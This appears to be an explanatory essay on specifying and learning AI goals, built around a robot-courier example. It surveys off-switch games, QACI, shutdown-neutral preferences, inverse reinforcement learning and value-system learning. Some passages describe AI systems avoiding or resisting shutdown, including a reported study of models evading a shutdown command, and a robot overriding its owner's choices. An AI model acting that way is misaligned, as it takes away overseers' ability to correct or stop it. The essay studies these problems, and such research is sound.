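A designer could try to filter the language instead of relying on training. Suppose no description may rank a plan that damages the flower bed above one that doesn't. Of the thirteen possible rankings of Careful, Stay and Fast, this rule removes the seven that put Fast above one or both of the others. Five of the remaining six are still misaligned with the owner. One of them ranks Stay first, so the robot does no harm but never delivers anything.

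Someone also has to define "damage" for the rule. If a neighbour hires the robot to dig up her flower bed and make room for vegetables, the rule forbids what she wants, so it removes every description that is aligned with her. A program that enforces the rule checks only the symbol "damaged", so if an engineer has connected that symbol to the wrong sensor, the program passes goals that ruin real flowers.

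Klassen and colleagues' approach to side effects is an attempt at a more general definition that avoids listing harms one by one. It may well prevent a great deal of damage, but somebody had to decide that people's ability to act is what needs protecting, and a different judgement about human values would give a different filter.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

Another option is to have the AI learn the objective instead of fixing it in advance. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats a person and a robot as players in a game with a shared reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which represents what the person wants and which only she knows. The robot starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible θ, and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. It tries to maximise the shared reward throughout,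 so it has a reason to learn what she wants before doing anything drastic.

A small example shows why such a robot might let its owner stop it. The courier is about to take the Fast route. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she doesn't mind about the flowers, in which case Fast is worth 7.5, and a 40% chance that she does, in which case Fast is worth −4.5. Its options are:

- Go ahead: 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.7.
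- Stay at home: 0.
- Propose the route and obey her answer: 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.5.

Asking her is best because she will stop the robot only when the trip would be bad for her. The robot's program contains no instruction to value obedience.

The result depends on the prior. If the robot thinks there is only a 1% chance that she minds, asking is worth 0.045 points more than going ahead. Waiting loses half a point per minute, so that gain doesn't justify even a six-second wait. If the prior gives zero probability to her caring about flowers, no evidence will change that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

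The value of asking also depends on the robot's model of the person. If the robot has the 40% prior and believes that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever she prefers, asking is worth 4.5 − 6.3e. Once e exceeds about 0.29, the robot does better by going ahead without asking. If it believed that she always chose what she liked least, it would treat her choices as evidence for the opposite reward.

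*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies how private information complicates this further. Suppose the robot can see that somebody has already dug up the flower bed, but the owner can't. She would tell the robot to stop, so it would score better by not giving her the chance. The paper also warns that the payoff in such a game may leave out part of what the person wants, so a robot that avoids shutdown to protect that payoff could be acting against her.

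Thorstad is more optimistic. A request to shut down is evidence that somebody expects a bad outcome. If an agent cares about human preferences, the request should raise its estimate of the danger, and it may then prefer to shut down. He compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. In his view, anyone who predicts catastrophic disobedience has to argue that AI systems will badly misunderstand what people want or largely not care about it.

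That is a fair demand for an argument about how likely disobedience is, but uncertainty doesn't fully answer the reversal argument. A language that can state the goal "maximise whatever she wants" can usually state "minimise whatever she wants" too, and a robot with the second goal would also have a reason to find out about the flowers.

### Pointing to values without stating them

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning still needs a list of the things the person might want. A more radical proposal leaves her values out of the goal and specifies only where to find them. People do something similar when they refer to "the contents of that box" without knowing what is inside.

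Leake and Persson, working at the research organisation Orthogonal, turned this idea into a mathematical plan called QACI, short for *question–answer counterfactual interval*. Leake explains the reasoning behind it more slowly as a conversation between fictional characters in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. Before anybody launches the AI, a person generates a file of random data, several gigabytes long, and looks at it. If it contains only noise, as it almost certainly will, she does nothing further. If it contained a question, she would spend about a week working out an answer and save that answer in a second file.
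2. A mathematical expression ranges over all possible worlds that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. In each world, it looks for the random file. The file is so long that it is unlikely to turn up anywhere except on her computer. Two more large files, one from before the random file and one from after it, help to identify the right world and the right moment.
3. The expression then describes what would have happened if the random file had contained a question instead, such as a request for a good way to score actions. It looks for the earliest answer that she would have saved.
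4. Her answer can include another question, which goes to another copy of the same week. She can pass notes to herself in this way through a very long chain of weeks, or through many weeks in parallel in case something goes wrong in one of them.
5. Eventually she returns a formula that gives every possible action a score. The AI searches for an action that scores highly, outputs that single action and stops.

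Nobody could calculate this expression exactly, since it involves simulating whole universes. The AI only has to make a good guess at the result, much as someone can guess what a friend would say without simulating the friend's brain. The question is set before the AI existed, which is meant to stop the AI from manipulating the person to get an easier answer.

The single action is less restrictive than it sounds, because Leake expects it to be building and launching a better AI. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the person in the imagined week may even choose the AI's decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into choices.

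*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post, defends plans of this kind against the complaint that nobody can compute them. It argues that a very capable AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of understanding the world, so the designer only needs to give it a goal that refers to those values, without stating them. If the reference succeeds, the AI will recognise that its long formula amounts to human values. The AI will understand what the designer meant even if the reference fails, but it will then pursue something else.

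Leake acknowledges several ways the reference could fail. The expression might pick out the wrong data by chance, though she hopes such errors would average out. A hostile AI elsewhere might forge the files on purpose. The plan is meant to prevent this by requiring a digital signature that would take an AI too much computation to produce, and by giving priority to the earliest answer. Somebody might also launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week. The plan also needs an AI that only searches for high-scoring actions and is confined so that it can influence the world only through its output.

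Even if all of that works, the AI pursues what the chosen person would ask for, so its goal is only as good as that person. Leake expects someone "reasonable" to ask for a future in which people can reflect on their values and philosophy can continue, rather than one in which everybody watches the most popular television programme of 2023, but a less reasonable person might ask for the latter.

A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* raised the same problem with Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Perhaps they had good values and made terrible mistakes, or more time to think would only have made them more effective. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. He conceded that if this is wrong, the choice of person becomes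 a huge problem. The commenter replied that he wouldn't trust even himself, because someone given "the keys to the universe" may not want what he wanted before. He would rather point the AI to a social process that most people could justifiably trust.

The reversal argument therefore applies to pointers too. A language that can refer to one person's answer can refer to somebody else's by naming a different file. If the scores run from 0 to 1, replacing each score s with 1 − s reverses the person's ranking. A pointer replaces one hard task, writing down everything that somebody cares about, with two others: choosing whom to ask and making the reference work. That could be a good exchange, because a person who is asked can mention the flowers that a designer forgot, but the formula doesn't determine whom the designer should choose.

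### Excluding one dangerous class of preferences

The last proposal has a narrower aim and comes closer to succeeding on purely formal grounds. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad sets out the theorem that makes this look difficult. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, plans ahead consistently, and cares about tampering with the button only because of its consequences. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

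For example, suppose the courier is on the Careful route and the owner has a 50% chance of switching it off at minute 3. Finishing the route scores 5 and being switched off scores −1.5, so the average is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Disabling the switch raises the average to 5. Under the reversed reward, finishing scores −5 and being switched off scores 1.5, so a courier that had to follow the route would switch itself off.

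The theorem doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and Thornley makes use of this by proposing that an agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. It may prefer one ten-minute history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-minute history and a three-minute one. Pressing the button changes how long the agent runs, so such an agent has nothing to gain by interfering. Thornley's designer adds these gaps in the agent's ranking deliberately, for safety, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats gaps in a ranking as a feature of human values that AI should respect.

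*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with uncertainty. In its version of the assistance game, the person's message includes a shutdown instruction. The robot can defer to that instruction, or it can block or cause its own shutdown.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to behave in Thornley's way. The agents move around a grid collecting coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game, which pushes it to choose between the available lengths at random. *Neutrality* measures how evenly it does so. *Usefulness* measures how well it does for the length it gets:

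Usefulness = the sum, over all lengths l, of P(l) × (average coins at length l) / (most coins achievable at length l).

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But Usefulness ignores how many coins each game length offers. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. If it chooses each length with probability 0.5 and always collects every coin available, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 100/100 = 1, the highest possible. It collects 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always chose the long game would collect 100. Thorstad objects that this loss can grow without limit, and he notes that Cullen and colleagues know about the problem.

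Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models were solving mathematics problems when they learned that the next command would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that explaining how to shut down eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad takes this as weak evidence for catastrophic disobedience, since shutdown only interrupted work the models had been told to do. The results are equally weak evidence of safety in long tasks where an agent has more to lose.

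POST qualifies the conclusion about formal languages. A program can measure the length of a run without knowing what anybody values, so a designer can exclude every preference for a longer or shorter run by a rule about form alone. This is consistent with the reversal argument, which concerns whether a language can exclude *all* misaligned goals. A language can exclude one dangerous class and still allow many other misaligned goals.

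The rule also excludes some aligned goals. If the courier's run ends when it finishes its plan, Careful lasts 10 minutes, Fast lasts 5 and Stay lasts 0. A POST robot then has no preference among the three, so by the strict condition it is misaligned with the owner on every pair. The designer can fix this by keeping the robot switched on for 10 minutes whichever plan it follows, which lets it rank the plans as the owner does. But it could also rank them in reverse, because reversing a POST ranking gives another POST ranking. Such a robot would drive through the flowers but have no reason to stop the owner from switching it off.

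## What human behaviour can and cannot settle

If the form of a goal can't rule out misalignment, we need information about people, and their behaviour is the most plentiful source. Suppose a program watches the robot courier's owner on days when she fetches parcels from the street herself. Like the robot, she can walk round the flower bed, cut through it, or leave the parcel where it is, and she always walks round.

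### Learning from actions and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains what someone does. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the person acts optimally, and characterised all the rewards that make a given policy the best one. Suppose the program is already given that the owner gains 10 points from a parcel and loses half a point per minute. She doesn't cut through the flower bed, though it would save her five minutes, so her penalty for ruining the flowers must be more than 2.5 points, but it could be any amount above that. A penalty of 3 fits her behaviour as well as her real penalty of 12, but it puts Fast at 4.5 points, above Stay, which reverses her preference between the two.

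A reward of zero for everything also fits the behaviour, because every policy then earns the same and walking round is as good as anything else. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can exclude a constant reward, whatever environment the experimenter chooses.

According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early methods dealt with this by picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the chosen reward can be extreme. If the designer caps penalties at 100, the widest margin over Fast comes from a flower penalty of 100. A robot with that reward would stay at home if the Careful route carried a 6% risk to the flowers, since 5 − 0.06 × 100 = −1. With the owner's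 real penalty, the trip would be worth about 4.3.

In learning from pairwise comparisons, people judge options instead of acting. As with the short clips earlier, the usual assumption is that people make random mistakes, and make fewer when the options differ more in value. A program can infer from the owner's choices how much her plans differ in value, but only relative to how erratic she is. Someone who cares twice as much and is twice as erratic would be equally likely to give the same answers. This is harmless for one person, because rescaling a reward doesn't change how it ranks her plans. But if two neighbours share a robot and the program assumes they are equally erratic, the more consistent neighbour will seem to care more.

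Many programs that learn from actions use the same rule, with the long-run value of each action in place of the value of an option. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the rule through economics and machine learning, where researchers interpret the randomness differently. Economists typically assume that the person chooses the best action for reasons an observer can't fully see. The usual formula in machine learning instead includes a direct preference for varied behaviour.

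The assumption that people's errors are random excludes the zero reward, because somebody with nothing at stake would choose each option equally often. But it also makes the program mistake habits for preferences. If the owner takes the same wrong turning every morning, random error is a poor explanation, so the program infers that she likes the detour.

### Rewards that differ only when the world changes

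Even when a person is noisily rational, her behaviour does not fully determine her reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, in one fixed environment with a known discount factor, behaviour determines a reward only up to potential-based shaping, however much data the program has.

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies in the environment where the program learned the reward, but it can change the ranking elsewhere. Suppose the owner turns left at the street, loses 2 points walking to the gate, and then gains 7 by carrying the parcel from there to the door. A program might instead learn 1 point for turning left and 4 for the rest. Each reward totals 5, so either one explains why she makes the trip.

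Then builders move the gate, and turning left leads to a wall where the trip ends. Under the owner's real reward, turning left is now worth −2, so staying at home is better. Under the learned reward, turning left is still worth 1, so a robot with that reward drives to the wall.

Watching the owner after the builders leave would expose the mistake. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments fixes the reward up to a constant, provided actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. They also describe other ways to narrow the possibilities:

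- The observer may already know the reward for one action in each state, such as 0 for staying at home. Everything else then follows from behaviour, but if that known value is wrong, the rest can be wrong too, even though the model fits perfectly.
- Observing experts who plan over different horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors, as Yao and colleagues showed in 2024.

Some questions can be answered without knowing the exact reward. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%. New routes on familiar roads resemble the trips in the data, so an error in the inferred reward may never matter if it appears only when a left turn starts leading somewhere different.

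In other settings, behaviour reveals less about the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose impatience changes with the delay, so that they might plan to walk round the bed tomorrow but cut through it when the time comes. Their behaviour generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out what someone with a different discount function should do. This is a problem for a designer who wants a robot to serve the owner's goals without copying her impatience.

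If the owner and the robot respond to each other, the data may reveal even less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward that would roughly reproduce a player's responses to others. Data from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even such a reward.

### Rational, perverse or indifferent

All these results assume that the person is rational or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns her reward into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. A pair explains her policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows π completely, and so can predict what she would do in every situation.

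Any reward can then explain her behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. Four explanations are worth comparing for the owner, who always walks round.

| Her reward | Her planner | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| R: parcels good, delay and damage bad | Picks the best plan | Careful |
| −R: parcels bad, delay and damage good | Picks the worst plan | Fast |
| Zero for everything | Walks round whatever she wants | Anything |
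| 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her, mistakes included |

The four make identical predictions about her behaviour, so observing more of it can't distinguish between them. Moving the gate won't help either, because each planner already specifies how she would react.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. "Pick the largest total, with 10 for a parcel, −0.5 per minute and −12 for damage" is no shorter than "pick the smallest total, with −10, 0.5 and 12". More generally, adding two minus signs turns any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity.

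The explanations in the last two rows of the table, the indifferent planner and the copying reward, are never much more complex than the simplest explanation of the owner's behaviour. Given any planner and reward that explain her behaviour, a program can produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn that policy into either of these two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than these, because separating wants from errors would require it to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, within and between cultures. The conclusion does not depend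 on this conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its reversal would be about as simple, and a robot that acted on the reversal would drive through the flowers.

The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language that encodes the right answer as a single "0", but they would need to know the right answer first. Favouring simple programs still doesn't identify the right answer when slow programs are penalised as well as long ones.

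### What has to be assumed

People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Nobody seriously believes, for example, that the owner hates parcels and always acts against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Their term for these is *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

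*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a reward from the behaviour of several people who all act imperfectly. Constant rewards still fit their behaviour, so the paper adds a weak assumption, that some baseline policy performs much worse than these people do, and picks the reward that makes this gap in performance widest. Acting at random can serve as the baseline if nothing more natural is available.

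If the baseline picks one of the owner's three plans at random, its average value under R is about 0.17, while she gets 5, a gap of 4.83. Under −R the gap is −4.83, and under the zero reward it is 0. Assuming that she does better than chance therefore rules out both the perverse and the indifferent explanations. It does not rule out the copying reward, because her own actions also score better than random ones under that reward. It is harder to decide which of her actions are mistakes. If she cuts through the tulip bed one rainy evening, either she panicked or she cares more about dry clothes than tulips, and the assumption is consistent with both.

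*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out what different data sources leave undetermined about a reward, and notes that combining them may remove some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person decides as well as what they do. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has a better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

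If Alice were a program, reading her code might settle the matter. One version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when her chances are poor. The reader would still have to know that the variable labelled "cards" tracks the cards. If Alice were human, someone would have to find the equivalent variables in her brain.

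A robot that is wrongly confident that its owner plans badly may also take decisions away from her, because doing so can score higher on the reward it attributes to her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding her reward, and note that their framework has no concept of self-determination to weigh against it.

### When the person is wrong about the machine

People act on what they believe as well as what they want, and an observer who sees only actions can't easily separate the two. If a visitor walks across a flower bed covered in snow, a program that assumes she knew the flowers were there will infer that she doesn't care about them. Knowing either what someone believes or what they want makes it easier to infer the other. Rawat and Rust mention researchers who inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win the game.

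The instructions people give a machine depend on what they believe about it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The user expected good tea but didn't say so. She did give the robot a plan, which was to fetch a ladder and climb up to the good leaves, but she didn't know that the robot can't climb.

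The robot can't carry out this plan, but it can still learn from it. Mechergui and Sreedharan have it simulate the plan in a model of the user's beliefs and list every fact that would be true at the end. They assume that her real goal consists of the request and perhaps some of these other facts. If there are five others, such as "the leaves are good" and "the robot used the ladder", there are 2⁵ = 32 possible goals.

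Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't help. She left out the rest because she can't imagine the robot doing otherwise, just as she would never tell it to make tea with water. Asking about single facts is more useful. If the robot can make everything true except the fact about the ladder, it may be enough to ask whether she would mind if it didn't use the ladder.

Under one definition, a stated goal is misaligned if the robot can achieve it without achieving the real goal. Misalignment therefore depends on what the robot can do as well as how the goal is worded. Suppose an owner wants a parcel delivered without damage to her flower beds. The instruction "Deliver the parcel" is misaligned if her robot can drive over the beds, but not if it can't leave the path. Upgrading the robot can therefore make an old instruction misaligned.

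The method needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs, and her plan must really achieve her goal in that model.

Feedback has a similar weakness. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what a person's ratings reveal about her goals if an observer knows how she forms beliefs about an AI's behaviour. Suppose the owner rates deliveries from her front door, where she can't see the flower bed. If she believes that a five-minute delivery means crushed flowers, her low rating for fast deliveries is evidence that she values the flowers. If she believes that the robot never leaves the path, her ratings would be the same whether she valued the flowers at 0 points or at 12. The paper uses the term *ambiguity* for what the ratings leave undetermined about her goals. Modelling her beliefs correctly shows how large the ambiguity is but may not remove it.

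### Whether a machine can learn a final goal

So far the program has had a fixed task, to find out what somebody wants. A more ambitious designer might hope that a machine would come to hold human goals as its own final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that no system can learn a final goal:

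1. Learning adjusts something in response to a measure of error. A blow to the head that happened to improve somebody's thinking wouldn't count.
2. A measure of error compares how things are with how they should be, so it requires a standard.
3. If a system adjusts a goal to meet a standard, the goal is only a means to that standard, which is the real final goal.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, fits the argument well. It learned to assign its queen a high value, but it will sacrifice the queen to win.

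The first two premises are plausible, but the third rests on a confusion between where a goal came from and what it is for. A child may take up the piano to please her parents and still be playing forty years later, after they have died. Their approval shaped the goal, but she no longer plays to get it. Likewise, the courier that learned to put parcels on doormats may keep seeking doormats even where they earn it nothing. Training can therefore produce a final goal, though not necessarily the intended one.

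Petersen proposes instead that a final goal can start out vague and the system can learn to specify it. His example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI with the fixed goal of realising the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI might assign a probability of 3% to one candidate description and 17% to another, then revise these figures as it learns about the person who wrote the description. Bostrom accepts that only the AI's beliefs about its goal change. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final value, much as Scrooge could be said to learn that happiness consists in good cheer and not in hoarding money.

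An agent still needs some way to choose between specifications. Petersen proposes that it look for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best overall, as a host might look for the wedding seating plan with the most congenial tables. He concedes that maximal coherence is then a fixed goal that the agent doesn't learn, so his proposal ends the regress rather than avoiding it.

Coherence is a weak stopping point because it depends on what the agent starts with. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist choosing between Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. Two coherent sets of weights lead to opposite choices. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4.

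Petersen would give an AI many simple rewards, such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and people's own reports of happiness, in the hope that it would look for their common cause. Faking all of these signals would be harder than faking one. He admits that nobody knows the right mixture, and that there may be only one chance to get it right with a superintelligence. He also describes a risk he calls *thinkful wishing*, in which a system adjusts its goals to match what is easy, as people do when they decide that something they can't get probably wasn't worth having. An AI courier with the vague goal of serving its owner well might find a few gates locked and conclude that she mostly wants to be left alone.

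### From what people choose to what a machine ought to do

Hume also supplies the starting point for Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*. Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data can establish the right goal for a machine. The argument has three premises:

1. Facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen.
2. Records of people's choices, rankings and corrections are facts.
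3. An aligned machine needs a goal that captures what ought to happen.

The second premise holds even when people express moral judgements, because "she said that reading her letters would be wrong" is a fact about what she said. The first is widely accepted, though some philosophers believe that there are moral facts. Spizzirri replies that even if there are, a designer still wouldn't know which moral theory is correct, or how to check that a program had tracked the moral facts rather than people's biases. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns evidence. Data can be good evidence for something without entailing it, as footprints in a flower bed are good evidence that somebody walked there.

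The third premise confuses two questions, what the owner prefers and whether a machine ought to satisfy her preferences. The strict condition for misalignment depends only on whether a goal description agrees with what she prefers, which is a fact about her. Her behaviour may not be enough to establish that fact, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, but it is still a fact. Hume's point applies fully to the second question. If she would enjoy seeing her neighbour's parcels stolen, even a perfect record of that preference wouldn't make it right to steal them.

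The natural reply is to state a norm openly and use data to fill in the details. For example, a designer might hold that a courier robot ought to deliver parcels in the way its owner prefers, provided this harms nobody else. If the owner prefers Careful to Fast and neither harms anyone else, it follows that the robot ought to choose Careful over Fast. Hume's rule permits this inference because one of the premises is a norm.

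Spizzirri anticipates this reply and argues that it only moves the gap, because assuming that people have a utility function is itself a normative commitment, and a false one if Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. But the designer's norm about parcels doesn't mention a utility function. It can work with an incomplete ranking, as long as it respects the preferences the owner has. Spizzirri objects that a machine has to choose something even when two values conflict, which reintroduces a weighting. But if the owner never formed a preference between the options, as with the two countries, the machine can choose for her without contradicting one.

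Spizzirri's preferred alternative also needs a norm. He wants machines to develop values through interaction, as children do, but accepts that designers would still have to choose the training environment and the criteria for success. A child raised among thieves may also develop values through interaction, and we couldn't tell from a record of the upbringing alone whether it went well. His argument therefore counts against expecting data to supply the norm, but not against learning from data once someone has stated and defended a norm.

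## Grounding a goal in named human values

A designer can state a norm by naming the human values that a machine should serve. The courier robot might have to act with care and give good service. Hundreds of guidelines for AI take this approach, but McKinlay and colleagues point out that they too often describe human values in vague terms. Developers then have to interpret the words, and may do so inconsistently. A developer can't rank the robot's plans by "care", for instance, until somebody says how much care each plan shows.

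Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and three colleagues at Rey Juan Carlos University in Spain propose a way to learn value systems from people in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate what a human value means in a particular setting from how much somebody cares about it.

### From names to scores

The method starts with a list of names, such as "care" and "service", and defines three things on top of it:

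- An *alignment function* gives every option a number for one human value. A higher number means that the option serves that human value better.
- A *grounding function* puts the alignment functions together, so that each option gets a list of scores, one per human value.
- A *value system* is one person's ranking of the options, based on those scores.

To turn the scores into a ranking, the researchers use a weighted sum,

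w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e),

where Aᵢ(e) is the score of option e for human value i, and wᵢ is the weight that the person gives to that human value. Two people can agree on every score and still rank the options differently because their weights differ.

Suppose the courier's owner gives care a weight of 2 and service a weight of 1, and a neighbour does the opposite.

| Plan | Care | Service | Owner's total | Neighbour's total |
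|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The owner's weights give her usual ranking, with Careful first and Fast last. The neighbour also puts Careful first but ranks Fast above Stay, preferring a fast delivery to none. Careful ranks first whenever care has more than a sixth of the total weight, so the robot couldn't tell which of the two it was working for from seeing them choose Careful. It could tell only from a choice between Stay and Fast.

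The method doesn't allow negative weights, so no weights can reverse the owner's ranking. Careful scores at least as high as Stay on both human values, so Stay can never rank above it. Unlike most formal languages for goals, this one is not closed under reversal. But this property depends on the plans' scores, and whoever assigned them had to know already that ruined flowers count against care. The language can still express rankings that are misaligned with the owner, including her neighbour's.

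Now suppose that the designer measures care by the absence of complaints. The robot takes the Fast route while everyone is out, so nobody sees the damage or complains. Fast then scores 1 for care, the same as the other two plans. With the owner's weights, Fast gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, while Careful still gets 2.8 and Stay 2, so the robot drives through the flower bed even though the names and weights haven't changed. Giving care a weight of 100 wouldn't help, since Fast would still beat Careful by 101 to 100.8. Anyone who checked only that the robot put care above service would find nothing wrong.

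The weights also mean little unless we know the units of the scores. In the researchers' example, a driver counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The highway has the higher weighted total, −5.4 against −5.6, although it is slower. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 for the city route and −0.6 for the highway, and the city route would have the higher total, −4.6 against −4.8.

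### Learning the meanings, then the weights

The program learns the meaning of each human value from comparisons. Somebody who knows the setting looks at two runs, h and h′, and says how much better one of them serves, say, service. The program treats the answer as a number between 0 and 1,

y = σ(A(h) − A(h′)),

where σ is the same curve that reward learners use for the probability of a choice. Here it stands for a degree of difference instead. For service, Careful against Stay gives about 0.69, and Fast against Careful gives about 0.55. The program then looks for scores that reproduce these answers.

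The researchers prove that if the scores reproduce every answer and a chain of comparisons links all the runs, the learned scores for those runs differ from the true ones only by a constant. Adding a constant shifts every plan's score equally, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

Asking which run is better would not be enough, because the answers would not determine the scale of the scores. If the program learned care scores half as large as the true ones, it would still get every comparison for care right. But the owner's weights would then give Careful a total of 1.8 and Stay and Fast 1 each, so the totals would no longer reflect her preference for Stay over Fast.

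People may find it hard to give such exact answers, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each run on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and converting the ratings. This is more practical, but it works only if a step on the care scale is worth as much as a step on the service scale, and raters have no obvious way to ensure this.

The program learns a person's weights from her behavior, using inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with some initial weights, calculates how often somebody with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares these frequencies with the person's own. It then adjusts the weights until the frequencies match.

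This assumes that people act on the listed human values and that anything else matters only to break ties. If the owner cuts through her own flower bed to catch a train, the program will lower its estimate of how much she values care.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The researchers tested both steps on simulated agents. In one test, a firefighter in a burning building can take actions such as evacuating people, fighting the fire and preparing equipment. The two human values are "professionalism", which means following good practice, and "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even in hard conditions. Hand-written rules score each action in each of 1,200 situations, and the program has to recover those scores from 10,000 comparisons between runs.

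The researchers combined the learned scores using six different sets of weights and checked the results on 1,000 random pairs of runs. The combined scores agreed with the rules on 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs. The program also recovered the weights of all six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

These figures measure agreement with the rules, and the rules themselves may contain a mistake. According to the text, evacuating people is less professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. The published formula for evacuating an occupied area is

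1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge,

where knowledge is 1 if she knows the building and 0 if she doesn't. At intensity 3, she scores 0.4 if she doesn't know the building and only 0.3 if she does, which is the wrong way round. This may be just a misprint. But if the simulation used the same formula, a program that learned it perfectly would have learned the mistake too, and its accuracy would have been no lower.

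The other test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Simulated drivers chose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the researchers scored from fuel use, a measure of discomfort and travel time. The program learned these scores almost perfectly, but it got some of the weights on the three values wrong.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
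| Weights of one simulated driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights that the program learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

With these weights, the program still reproduced the driver's choice of routes. Roads that save time tend to save fuel as well, so the program could move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing which route came out best. The learned weights correctly ranked 95.0% of random pairs of routes, most of which this driver would never take. The errors in the other 5.0% are enough to make the description misaligned with her.

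A designer might want named human values because the weights are easy to read, but anyone reading these weights would conclude that the driver cares somewhat about sustainability, when she doesn't care about it at all. If she switched to a car whose fuel use had little to do with speed, a navigation system with these weights might send her on slower routes to save fuel.

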